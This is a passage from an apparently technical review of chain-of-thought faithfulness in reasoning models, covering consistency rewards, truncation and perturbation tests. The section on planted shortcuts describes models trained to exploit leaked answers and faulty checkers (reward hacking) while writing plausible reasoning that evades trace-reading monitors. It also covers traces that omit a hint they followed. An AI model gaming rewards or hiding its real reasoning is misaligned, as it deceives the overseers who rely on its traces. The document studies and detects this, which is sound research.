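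Huang and colleagues also used option shuffling as a test, measuring how often the model picked the same option before and after the shuffle. On MMVU, the rate was 31.4% before GRPO, 49.8% after it and 74.6% with ACRE, so GRPO improved consistency by this measure. The rates before GRPO were low because many traces end with a phrase like "thus the answer is (C)", and C is a different option after shuffling. On another benchmark, VideoMME, the model kept its choice only 12.5% of the time before GRPO, whereas random picks among four options would agree 25% of the time. A low score can therefore come from following the trace too literally rather than ignoring it.

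Jia and colleagues had a judge model rank the correct responses to each question by the quality of their reasoning. Three responses with no ties would get adjustments of +0.5, 0 and −0.5, from best to worst. Average accuracy reached 55.9%, and 54.7% of all responses were both correct and consistent.

The table gives inconsistency rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in per cent. The studies define inconsistency differently, so only comparisons within a row are safe.

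| Study and test | Before GRPO | After GRPO | With the study's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kancheti and colleagues, seven spatial benchmarks | 7.4 | 26.1 | 1.7 |
| Huang and colleagues, MMVU | 17.7 | 20.3 | 17.2 |
| Huang and colleagues, MathVista | 14.8 | 18.7 | 12.5 |
| Jia and colleagues, correct but inconsistent | 1.7 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, first-person video | not reported | 42.1 | 17.6 |
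| Cao and colleagues, PuzzleVQA | not reported | 16.3 | 3.4 |

Accuracy rose along with consistency in all of these cases, so the models didn't need contradictory traces to answer well. It is less clear whether they started to use their reasoning. Before CORA's training, the model noted that the traffic cone looked smaller than the trailer and took this as a sign that the cone was further away. After training, it still noted that the cone looked smaller, but wrote that the cone's "size and position" suggested it was closer, which matched its answer. A model could earn any reward for agreement by settling on an answer first and writing a trace to fit, so some researchers instead reward reasoning that causally affects the answer.

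Consistency rewards can also fail when the model has an easier way to earn them. Zhao and colleagues rewarded only correct answers with consistent reasoning, which preserved consistency. But when they also added captions and opening lines of reasoning, some true and some false, to some training questions, the model learned to follow the true ones instead of learning to tell true from false.

### What a contradiction proves

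A contradiction between the trace and the answer is good evidence that the model didn't take its answer from the trace's conclusion, though an earlier line of the trace may still have helped. Agreement tells us even less about how the model reached its answer, because the two can match without either depending on the other. If a model produced its trace and its answer independently, and each was right 95% of the time on questions with two options, they would agree on 90.5% of questions. If each were right only 60% of the time, they would agree on 52%. A low inconsistency rate on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model used its reasoning.

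Multiple-choice questions produce another kind of contradiction, because the model has to pick an option even when its reasoning has failed. One MathVision question asks which of five buildings can't be made from another building by moving one cube. In its trace, Qwen2.5-VL-7B concluded that none of the five could be made this way, which left all five as possible answers, and it chose A. That choice looks more like a forced guess than the result of a hidden method.

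Judges also make mistakes. When Zhao and colleagues compared three judge models, all three agreed on 89% to 94% of responses, depending on the benchmark. With that much disagreement, an inconsistency rate of 8% could be largely noise. The rise from 7.4% to 26.1% is too large to dismiss as noise, unless the traces also became harder to judge. They may have, because Kancheti and colleagues told the judge to treat vague traces as uncertain but allowed it to reply only yes or no.

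There is also direct evidence that vision models' traces affect their answers. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) inserted a false statement, such as the wrong colour for a wall, at the start of the traces of ten reasoning models. On questions about everyday scenes that they could otherwise answer, the models gave the answer implied by the false statement 46% of the time. With a neutral sentence in the same place, 94% of their answers were correct. The models relied heavily on the trace, even with the image available to correct it. Contradictions in some responses therefore don't show that a model generally ignores its reasoning.

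A model may still have done useful computation when its trace is invalid. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* using iGSM, a program that generates school-style arithmetic problems and can check every step of a solution. They trained small text-only models, with 124 million parameters, to reproduce traces and answers, without reinforcement learning. One model, trained on traces that belonged to other problems, never wrote a valid trace but correctly answered 82% of problems that needed no more operations than those in training.

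A model trained to answer without any trace got 88%, which makes that result less surprising. The model solved the short problems without help from the swapped traces. On problems with 15 operations, its accuracy was only 20%, close to the roughly 15% it could get by always answering zero.

In a second, more convincing experiment, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the text of the first 30% of sentences in each training trace. The resulting model never wrote a valid trace either, but it solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model without traces. A partly unreadable trace evidently helped it calculate, although much of that help may have come from the intact sentences at the end.

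### How far this reaches text-only models

The same study shows that text-only models can give correct answers after invalid reasoning even when they weren't trained with an answer-only reward. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model only on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations. Of its correct answers, 0.5% followed an invalid trace at 15 operations and 31.6% did at 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations contained no error that a reader could find without comparing them with the problem. Harder questions alone can therefore produce the mismatch, so a high rate on a difficult benchmark isn't enough to show that the reward caused it.

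These traces were invalid as derivations, but that does not mean they supported a different answer. The same caveat applies to the text-only results from Wen and colleagues and from Nie and colleagues, who found flawed or unsupported steps behind correct answers. None of these studies measured how often GRPO makes a text-only model give a final answer that contradicts the conclusion of its own reasoning.

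There are reasons to expect fewer contradictions from text-only models. A vision model can answer from details of an image that it never put into words, or described wrongly, whereas a text-only model's trace can quote everything in the question. Lyu and colleagues found that when they replaced the image with a written description, their models overcame the false statement 86% of the time instead of 50%. In the published version of *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) report that models trained with their consistency bonus also did well on text-only reasoning benchmarks. This shows that the training transfers to text, but not that text-only models had the same problem. There is good evidence that contradictions rise in vision models of about seven billion parameters answering mostly multiple-choice questions, but the rates in these studies can't be used to estimate how often a text-only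 model would contradict itself.

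## What truncation experiments show

Truncation tests try to measure directly whether a model needed its reasoning trace. Reading the trace can expose a contradiction, but it can't show this. Experimenters cut the trace short, force the model to answer, and compare this answer with the one it gave after the full trace. If the two match, the missing text didn't determine the answer, but the model may have answered without any reasoning or finished its reasoning before the cut.

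### Early answering

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 traces per question, averaging only four sentences each. In a test they called early answering, they cut each trace after every sentence, and also removed it entirely, and asked the model for its answer each time.

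The trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. The score in the table is 0 if every shortened trace leads to the original answer, and rises as more lead to a different one.

| Task | Early-answering score | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
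| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

Some of the low scores were almost unavoidable. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time with or without a trace, so the two answers could differ in at most 8% of cases. The LogiQA result is more surprising because the traces often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

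This model was trained on human preferences between responses, not with RLVR, so the experiment doesn't test answer-only rewards. It does show that models wrote unused reasoning before RLVR became common. A low score after RLVR is therefore weak evidence that the reward caused the problem, unless the same model scored higher before RLVR.

### Scoring the change in probability

Counting changed answers misses cases where the trace only makes the model more confident. In their study of outcome rewards, Yu and colleagues therefore track the answer's probability. Their measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), starts from the probability that the model gives its answer $y$ after only the first $k$ tokens of its trace:

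$$p_k = \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z_{1:k})$$

They compare each $p_k$ with $p_T$, the probability after the full trace of $T$ tokens, and average the differences:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has only two outcomes, giving the answer $y$ or not giving it, so the divergence is

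$$\text{JS}(p, q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2}$$

where $H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event in bits. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose an experimenter cuts a trace at ten evenly spaced points, the last of which is the end of the trace:

| Probability of the final answer | JS before the change | CIR |
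|---|---|---|
| 0.9 at the first nine points, 0.95 at the last | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 at the first five points, 0.95 at the last five | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 at the first nine points, 0.95 at the last | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Without the trace, the model would almost certainly have given the same answer in the first row and probably a different one in the other two. The answer depends on the trace just as much in the second row as in the third, but the second row's score is much lower because the answer becomes probable earlier. CIR therefore measures when the answer becomes probable as well as how much the trace matters.

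The score also depends on the model's final confidence. If the probability in the third row rose from 0.1 to only 0.5 at the last point, CIR would be 0.13 instead of 0.56. Training could raise the score just by making the model more confident in the answers its traces lead to. A long answer, such as a whole matrix, may have a low probability even after a useful trace. If its probability rises twentyfold at the very end, from 0.01 to 0.2, CIR is only 0.075.

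Yu and colleagues also score each trace with their separate-reader test, using GPT-4o-mini, and call the result Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR). If $z'$ is the trace without the model's answer, then

$$\text{SR} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}(x, z') = \hat{y}(z') \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the reader's answer, produced with or without the question $x$. The reader's two answers must match each other, but they need not match the model's answer. The derivation of −11 followed by the answer 10 could pass, because the reader might answer −11 both times. The choice of reader seems to matter little, since scores from GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini correlated at 0.97.

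### The same models before and after training

Yu and colleagues measured both scores before and after training Qwen2.5-3B on each of 40 ReasoningGym tasks. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, and 18 tasks ended with a CIR below 0.1. The results are mixed. Training lowered the traces' causal importance on about half the tasks, roughly as expected if it moved the score up or down at random.

Still, tasks that started with a higher CIR tended to end with a higher one (rank correlation 0.40), and the same was true of SR (0.62). Traces that began unused or uninformative rarely recovered. This fits the earlier evidence that answer-only rewards mainly amplify useful reasoning that a model already produces.

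Accuracy gains were a poor guide to causal importance. Their rank correlation with gains in CIR was 0.17, which wasn't statistically significant, compared with 0.57 for gains in SR. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of tasks with smaller improvements. Accuracy can therefore rise moderately while reasoning becomes less informative, as happened on the matrix puzzle.

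The results for other models don't form a simple pattern either. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with low scores on most tasks, and Llama 3.2 3B on many. With Qwen2.5-7B, SR generally improved, but CIR stayed near zero on some tasks. The researchers repeated the training on five tasks with Dr. GRPO, which removes GRPO's bias toward short correct responses. The Qwen models' traces remained much the same, so this bias probably wasn't the main cause.

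On the hardest MATH problems, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This is good evidence that the same kind of reward can make a model rely more on its trace, although part of the rise in CIR may reflect greater confidence.

An example from this experiment shows that both scores are poor measures of valid reasoning. The question asks for the area between $y = |x|$ and $y = -|x| + 3$. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. After training, the model described it as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculated ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. Although the triangle is wrong, a reader could easily recover 4.5 from this trace, and the answer may well have depended on the calculation.

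The eight puzzles with worked solutions are the clearest evidence that the starting point matters. Without the solutions, reinforcement learning lowered CIR from about 0.1 to 0.05 and SR from about 0.2 to below 0.1. After fine-tuning on 64 or more solutions, the same answer-only training ended with a CIR of about 0.4 and an SR of about 0.65 to 0.75. Yu and colleagues also raised both scores without any worked solutions by adding CIR and SR to the reward.

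### Detecting a planted shortcut

A truncation test is more convincing when experimenters already know how the model got its answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, arranged this by planting loopholes in the training of Qwen2.5 models. In one maths version, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. In programming tasks, the prompt similarly contained a solution, or the checker passed any program containing the word "else".

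The models learned to exploit these loopholes while writing plausible reasoning. When asked how many ways seven books can be arranged under certain conditions, the model wrote "2! * 2! * 3! * 4 = 48", but the product is 96. The prompt had leaked the correct answer, 48. With the other maths loophole, a model calculated 115,200 and then answered −115,200. Text-only models can evidently learn to contradict their reasoning when a faulty checker rewards them for it.

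The researchers' test, TRACE, cuts each trace at several percentages of its length. In maths, they sample five answers at each cut and average the rewards, using the same faulty reward as in training. They plot this average against the share of the trace kept, and the area under the curve is the TRACE score. The score is close to 0 if a model earns nothing until its trace is complete, and 1 if it earns the full reward from the start. A high TRACE score therefore corresponds to a low CIR.

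In the version with leaked answers, Wang and colleagues labeled cheating responses independently by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one and checking whether the model now failed. With TRACE, they flagged a response as cheating if its score was above the same model's average before reinforcement learning. They compared TRACE with a language model that read the full trace for signs of cheating. They scored both methods by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that were really cheating with the share of cheating responses that the method flagged.

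For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with leaked answers, the results were:

| Task | TRACE | Trace-reading monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | nearly 1.0 | about 0.7 |
| Programming | 0.6 | below 0.1 |

When only some of the maths problems had a loophole, TRACE still scored above 0.8. Across the main experiments, the researchers report gains of more than 65% over a 72-billion-parameter monitor in maths and more than 30% over a 32-billion-parameter monitor in programming. They couldn't use the test on Qwen2.5-1.5B with the "else" loophole because that model had stopped writing traces.

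These results show that truncation can reveal a shortcut that readers miss. They also support the critics' basic claim, since an answer-only reward trained models to write reasoning that didn't produce their answers. But the researchers had put the shortcut in the prompt or the checker themselves, so the results don't show how often ordinary training data contain one.

*Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (2026) points out that if the leaked answer stays in the prompt during the test, a model's early success may come from its continued access to that answer and not from anything in the trace. The test can still detect that a shortcut exists, but to find out what the shortened trace contributes, an experimenter would have to hide the leaked answer before asking for an early response.

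### Finding the answer and then checking it

The main objection to truncation tests is that a model may find the answer midway through its trace and spend the rest checking it. Cutting out the checks won't usually change the answer, even though the model needed the earlier reasoning to reach it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such overthinking could inflate TRACE scores.

Checking can also be useful when it rarely changes the answer. Suppose a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, and checking corrects half of its mistakes without introducing any. Accuracy rises to 90%, even though the answer changes in only one trace out of ten. A truncation test would classify the checking in the other nine as unused, but an answer-only reward would still favour checking because it raises accuracy.

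Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured how much of a trace a model could do without. They divided 1,880 traces with correct answers into steps, then cut each trace after successive steps and forced an answer. If $k^*$ is the first step after which the forced answer is correct and $N$ is the total number of steps, the redundancy is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}$$

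A 20-step trace that first gives the right answer after step 4 has a redundancy of 80%. The average was above 60% for all four models on both sets of maths problems:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Hardest MATH-500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 69.0% | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 91.0% | 84.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5% | 61.3% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 90.9% | 82.6% |

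In one 86-step trace, DeepSeek-R1 effectively solved a question about the domain of $\log x^2$ in the first step, then rederived the result in a dozen ways and considered whether "log" meant the natural logarithm. In a 45-step base conversion, every step was necessary. Both traces are about equally typical of what people call long reasoning, but a truncation test would give opposite results for them.

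The redundancy figures probably overstate how early the models settled on their answers. The definition uses the first correct forced answer, so a lucky guess counts even if the next few forced answers are wrong. For example, a ten-step trace might give the right answer after step 2, wrong answers after steps 3 to 7, and the right answer again from step 8 onwards. Its redundancy would be 80%, even though only the last two steps came after the answer settled.

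Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used the last change in the answer instead. They forced Qwen3-4B to answer after every sentence, on tasks including maths, multiple-choice questions and choosing a software tool. The answer changed in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The 32% figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks, because tool choices almost never changed, while about half of the multiple-choice questions had at least one lasting change.

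Their measure has the opposite weakness, because one stray forced answer near the end can make the whole trace look necessary. Brief reversals, such as from C to B and back to C, occurred about three times per trace on the maths and multiple-choice questions. Datta and colleagues filtered these out by requiring a new answer to persist for several sentences. Stopping early still lowered accuracy by two percentage points while saving about 500 tokens per question, so the text after the apparent decision had some use.

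Redundant reasoning is also much easier to identify afterwards than while the model is writing. Zhai and colleagues needed the reference answer to find the first correct step. When they instead stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number, the traces became 68% shorter, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%. The model often repeated an intermediate result before doing the last calculation.

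### Do answer-only rewards make overthinking inevitable?

Zhai and colleagues argue that the redundancy follows from the reward itself. In their model, a problem requires $K$ successful steps. At each moment, the reasoner can attempt a step that succeeds with probability $p$, write something that makes no progress, or stop and answer. It earns 1 if it has at least $K$ successes when it stops and 0 otherwise, regardless of the trace's length. They prove that no strategy with a finite expected length is optimal.

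This claim is too strong if the reasoner can tell when a step has succeeded. It could then keep trying until it has $K$ successes, which would always earn the reward and take only $K/p$ attempts on average, or six if $K$ is 3 and $p$ is one half. The proof doesn't cover this strategy because it assumes that the successes in a given number of attempts follow a binomial distribution, which isn't true when the decision to stop depends on the successes so far. The proof also constructs a strategy to beat all finite ones, but that strategy is itself finite, since it only has to continue until it reaches $K$ successes.

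The theorem is more accurate for a reasoner that can't tell how well it is doing. With the same numbers, six attempts would produce at least three successes 66% of the time, and twelve attempts would do so 98% of the time. Each further attempt helps a little, and the reward doesn't penalize it. Real models are somewhere between the two cases. An answer-only reward therefore encourages extra reasoning to the extent that the model is unsure how well it is doing, but neither encourages nor penalizes pointless steps.

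There is good evidence that a model's internal activations partly indicate when it has finished reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read these activations, to predict the model's final answer from part of its trace. Stopping when a probe was confident cut tokens by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, and by 30% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while accuracy stayed similar.

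Those two savings also support the view that how much the answer depends on the reasoning varies with the task. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B often had the final answer from the beginning, long before a monitor could find it in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, the probes, the forced answers and the monitor were all much less accurate at first and improved as the reasoning went on. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probes detected large shifts in the model's expected answer, so at least some of the checking in these traces reflects real uncertainty.

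### Forced answers are unnatural inputs

During RLVR, a model ends its own reasoning trace before it answers. In a truncation test, an experimenter cuts the trace off, sometimes mid-sentence, and makes the model answer immediately. The model may perform badly because this situation is unfamiliar, even if it already had the information it needed.

Confusion after a cut tends to move the answer away from the original, which mostly makes traces look more important than they are. This is therefore a stronger reason to doubt high CIR scores than low ones. It could also affect comparisons over time, because a model that has practised answering only after complete traces may get worse at answering after partial ones. CIR would then rise even if the model normally used its reasoning no more than before.

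Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained to imitate it and found that forced answering did better relative to the probes as model size increased. They suggest that the unfamiliar prompt may be the reason. If so, forced answers underestimate how much information about the answer small models hold partway through a trace. This matters for RLVR because most of the before-and-after evidence comes from small models. An experimenter can also change truncation scores by inserting a single sentence.

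The result can also depend heavily on which model reads the shortened traces. When Zhai and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-4o-mini as the reader, Qwen3-30B-Thinking's redundancy fell from about 91% to between 31% and 34%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell only to about 58%. The researchers think Qwen3 is especially good at extracting answers from its own style of writing. A simpler possibility is that Qwen3 could often solve the problem from the question alone. The researchers could have checked this by forcing an answer with no trace, but their shortest trace contained one step.

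*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more natural test, which keeps the beginning of a trace and has the model write the rest many times. This measures how much the text so far changes the answers the model usually reaches, without forcing it to answer early. In the paper's decision-making tasks, artificial edits to a trace had small and unstable effects compared with resampling. The method takes a lot of compute for long traces, though, because each cut requires many complete continuations.

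An alternative to cutting the trace is to test whether a simple probe can read the final answer from a model's activations before the reasoning begins, as *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) does. But if a probe can predict the answer, that doesn't necessarily mean the answer is fixed. A model might lean towards C at the start and still give a different answer if the reasoning pointed elsewhere.

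### What a low score can and cannot show

A low CIR is good evidence that most of the trace did not change how likely the model was to give this answer. If the model reliably gives the same answer with no trace, the written reasoning wasn't necessary for that question. Getting the same answer after half the trace is much weaker evidence, because the first half may contain all the reasoning the model needed.

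Even an answer that never changes doesn't prove that the reasoning is only a justification written afterwards. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models on commonsense, analytical and science questions. Models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning changed their initial answer 24% of the time, ordinary instruction-tuned models 25%, and models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces 65%. But in QwQ-32B, one of the models trained with reinforcement learning, confidence often moved during the trace even when the final answer matched the first. The model may have considered another option and rejected it.

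A low CIR does not mean that a trace is unfaithful. A trace could accurately report that the model recognised the answer immediately and then checked it for forty lines. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, separate faithfulness from efficiency for this reason, and note that a model can faithfully describe a detour that contributes nothing to its answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that some traces led the imitation-trained models step by step to an answer suggested by a hint in the prompt, but never mentioned the hint. These traces would have a high CIR and still mislead a reader about why the model chose the answer.

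A model can also score highly without useful reasoning. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's immediate answer matched its usual reasoned answer on 67% of questions. Reasoning changed the answer on about a third, but improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on questions similar to the training data. Most of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another, or been corrections offset by new errors.

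Low scores are most convincing when the trace is also insufficient. If a model had found the answer midway and then checked it, a reader could usually recover the answer from the working. On a small sudoku, however, Qwen2.5-3B wrote only that it would deduce the missing numbers by making each row, column and block contain every digit once, which left no solution for later text to check. The checking objection therefore has little force for the ReasoningGym tasks where both scores ended near zero. A copy of the model trained to answer directly did about as well on those tasks.

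The objection is much stronger for large reasoning models, because their long traces often contain a complete solution followed by repeated checks. A low truncation score may therefore mean only that the model wrote more than it needed to. The studies of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS also tested finished models, not the same models before reinforcement learning. They show that much of the text comes after the answer has become available, but they don't show that answer-only rewards made the models rely less on their reasoning.

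## What perturbation experiments show

A perturbation test changes the content of a reasoning trace by adding an error, deleting a step or reordering the steps. In one version, called adding mistakes, the experimenter puts an error into a reasoning step and checks whether the final answer changes. Lanham and colleagues introduced it in the same 2023 paper as their early-answering test, which cuts the trace short instead.

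If inserting an error into a reasoning step changes the final answer, the answer depended on the trace. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have been using that step, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. The answer alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

### Ignoring an error or correcting it

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to separate these explanations by reading what the model wrote after the error. They started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the trace, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. In one example, someone with 5 apples buys 3 more, and the altered step says that she buys 7, for a total of 12. Jia and Mu sort the possible continuations into three groups:

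- **Silent bypass:** the model writes that she has 8 apples and never mentions the 7.
- **Self-correction:** the model points out that the problem says 3, not 7, and gets 8.
- **Error propagation:** the model carries on with 12 and gives a wrong answer.

The experiments used Gemma-2-9B-IT, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, and three benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). The GSM8K perturbations changed numbers and arithmetic operators. The MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard perturbations inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is correct.

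| Benchmark | Accuracy before the change | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu conclude that traces are decorative on tasks that are easy for the model and start to determine the answer as tasks get harder. "Decorative" is too strong for GSM8K. The experiment alters a single step, after which the model can write any number of new steps with the question still in its prompt. A model that writes "so she has 8 apples" after a step ending in 12 may have recomputed the sum from the question. Its answer would then depend on written reasoning, though not on the altered step. A bypass rate of 94.5% therefore doesn't show that the model could have answered without a trace.

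Later errors also mattered less. Across all three benchmarks, 33.5% of early errors propagated, compared with 27.4% of those in the middle and 22.5% of those near the end. Jia and Mu think this is partly because an early error leaves more steps for the model to get wrong. Another likely reason is that, late in a trace, the model already has several correct steps to work from.

The boundary between bypass and self-correction depended mostly on the wording of the judge's instructions. Jia and Mu had a language model, Claude Haiku, label the unclear cases. They then had it relabel all 15,336 continuations that didn't propagate the error, using four versions of the prompt. The share it labeled silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The propagation rate didn't change, because it depends on whether the final answer is wrong.

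In a typical disputed case, the altered step claims that "not(True)" is True, and the model then calculates with the correct value, False, without comment. The original prompt told the judge to count this as an implicit correction. Two people also labelled 500 continuations independently, using a definition of self-correction that required some sign that the model had noticed the error, and agreed on 97.4% of them. Of the 119 continuations originally labelled self-correction, both people labelled 86 as bypass, so the table above overstates how often the model corrected itself.

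That agreement shows that people can apply the definition consistently, but not why the model wrote False. The model might have registered the false claim and overridden it, or never used it, and the text would look the same either way.

Jia and Mu also trained probes on Gemma's activations to look for the difference inside the model. A probe for bypass agreed with the judge about 80% of the time, but it had learned from the judge's labels. On 198 continuations labelled by a person, it was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for always guessing bypass. While the model was writing, adding the activation pattern associated with error propagation didn't make it switch from one kind of behaviour to another. Adding a combination of eight such patterns at the strongest setting switched about a quarter of the error-propagating cases.

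### Difficult questions and convincing errors

The rise from 3.9% to 40.9% might not be due to difficulty, since GSM8K was the only benchmark with altered numbers. Jia and Mu therefore tested both kinds of error on GSM8K and on multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task. The table gives the error propagation rates.

| Kind of error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
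| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Neither kind of error had much effect on Gemma on GSM8K, so the low rate there wasn't due to weak errors. The size of the numerical error also made little difference. On multistep arithmetic, adding 1 to a number did about as much damage as doubling it and adding 3.

A regression on 28,584 continuations attributed 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. The 0.8% understates the effect of the kind of error. On multistep arithmetic, a wrong number propagated more than three times as often as a false statement, presumably because it corrupts the calculation directly. The regression treated multistep arithmetic as a separate, hardest level of difficulty that contained only numerical errors, so it attributed some of their extra effect to difficulty. When Jia and Mu merged this level with the rest of BIG-Bench Hard,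 difficulty still accounted for 97.1% of the explained variation. Neither percentage shows how much of the total variation difficulty explains.

Comparisons that use the same errors throughout provide better evidence. Each of five kinds of false statement propagated more often on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU, by 13 to 24 percentage points. Within MMLU, where every question has four options, propagation ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts. Gemma's accuracy was 93% on high-school psychology but only 36% on college mathematics, where 52.2% of errors propagated.

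Some of this pattern probably reflects guessing. Jia and Mu kept only questions that the model had answered correctly. If a model can reliably answer 15% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, it will score about 36%, and nearly 60% of its correct answers will be guesses. At 93% accuracy, fewer than 3% of its correct answers would be guesses. A confident false statement could easily change a guess. High propagation on a hard subject may therefore show that the model was guessing, not that it had worked out its original answer in the trace.

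The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is also too high. The two annotators checked 35 of its continuations that the scoring program had marked as wrong and found that 14 were right. In most of those 14, the program had mistaken a stray letter "A" for the answer. In a small random sample, the annotators found propagation in 6 of 25 continuations on BIG-Bench Hard, 4 of 27 on MMLU and none of 8 on GSM8K. The benchmarks stay in the same order, but the gap between BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU is much smaller and less certain.

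The overall pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was weaker on all three benchmarks. Its propagation rates were 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. An error's effect evidently depends on how hard the question is for the model. This fits the view that how much a model uses its reasoning varies with the task.

### A model trained on another model's reasoning

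Jia and Mu's third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had much lower propagation rates of 5.1% on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. It is a distilled model, which learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces and didn't go through reinforcement learning itself. Jia and Mu nevertheless call it RL-trained and suggest that reinforcement learning had taught it to check itself.

The experiment also left most of this model's reasoning untouched. Like DeepSeek-R1, the model writes a long private trace before a shorter set of steps, and Jia and Mu altered only the later steps. The model could therefore take the right answer from the private trace, which is the reverse of the problem with Fu and colleagues' test. It also scored 38.5% on GSM8K before any alteration, compared with about 85% in DeepSeek's published results. Jia and Mu attribute this to always choosing the most probable next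 token instead of sampling. The model wasn't performing normally, and its low propagation rates are weak evidence about RLVR.

### Planted reasoning before and after RLVR

*RFEval* more usefully compares versions of the same model at different stages of training. The benchmark has 7,186 questions on code, mathematics, logic, tables, medical abstracts, law and paper reviewing. For each question, OpenAI's o3 wrote plausible but flawed reasoning that led towards a particular wrong answer. The experimenters put this text at the start of the tested model's reasoning trace, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue.

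They compared the result with the model's normal response. Let $z$ and $y$ be the normal trace and answer, $z'$ and $y'$ the trace and answer that the model writes after the planted reasoning, and $S$ the position that a piece of text supports, such as option A. The planted reasoning has causal influence if it changes the position of either the trace or the answer:

$$\kappa = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S(z') \neq S(z) \text{ or } S(y') \neq S(y) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

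The model counts as faithful on a question only if $\kappa = 1$ and both responses are consistent from beginning to end. It may change position partway through a response only if it identifies the flaw that justifies the change. The score excludes questions where the planted reasoning supports the model's normal position.

Across twelve open models, 49.7% of the tested cases were unfaithful. The table below gives faithfulness scores for two families of seven-billion-parameter models, Xiaomi's MiMo and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, with the share of questions that qualified for the test in brackets.

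| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% (69%) | 65.9% (42%) |
| SFT only | 60.1% (74%) | 61.4% (70%) |
| RLVR only | 58.7% (54%) | not tested |
| SFT, then RLVR | 46.3% (72%) | 50.9% (73%) |

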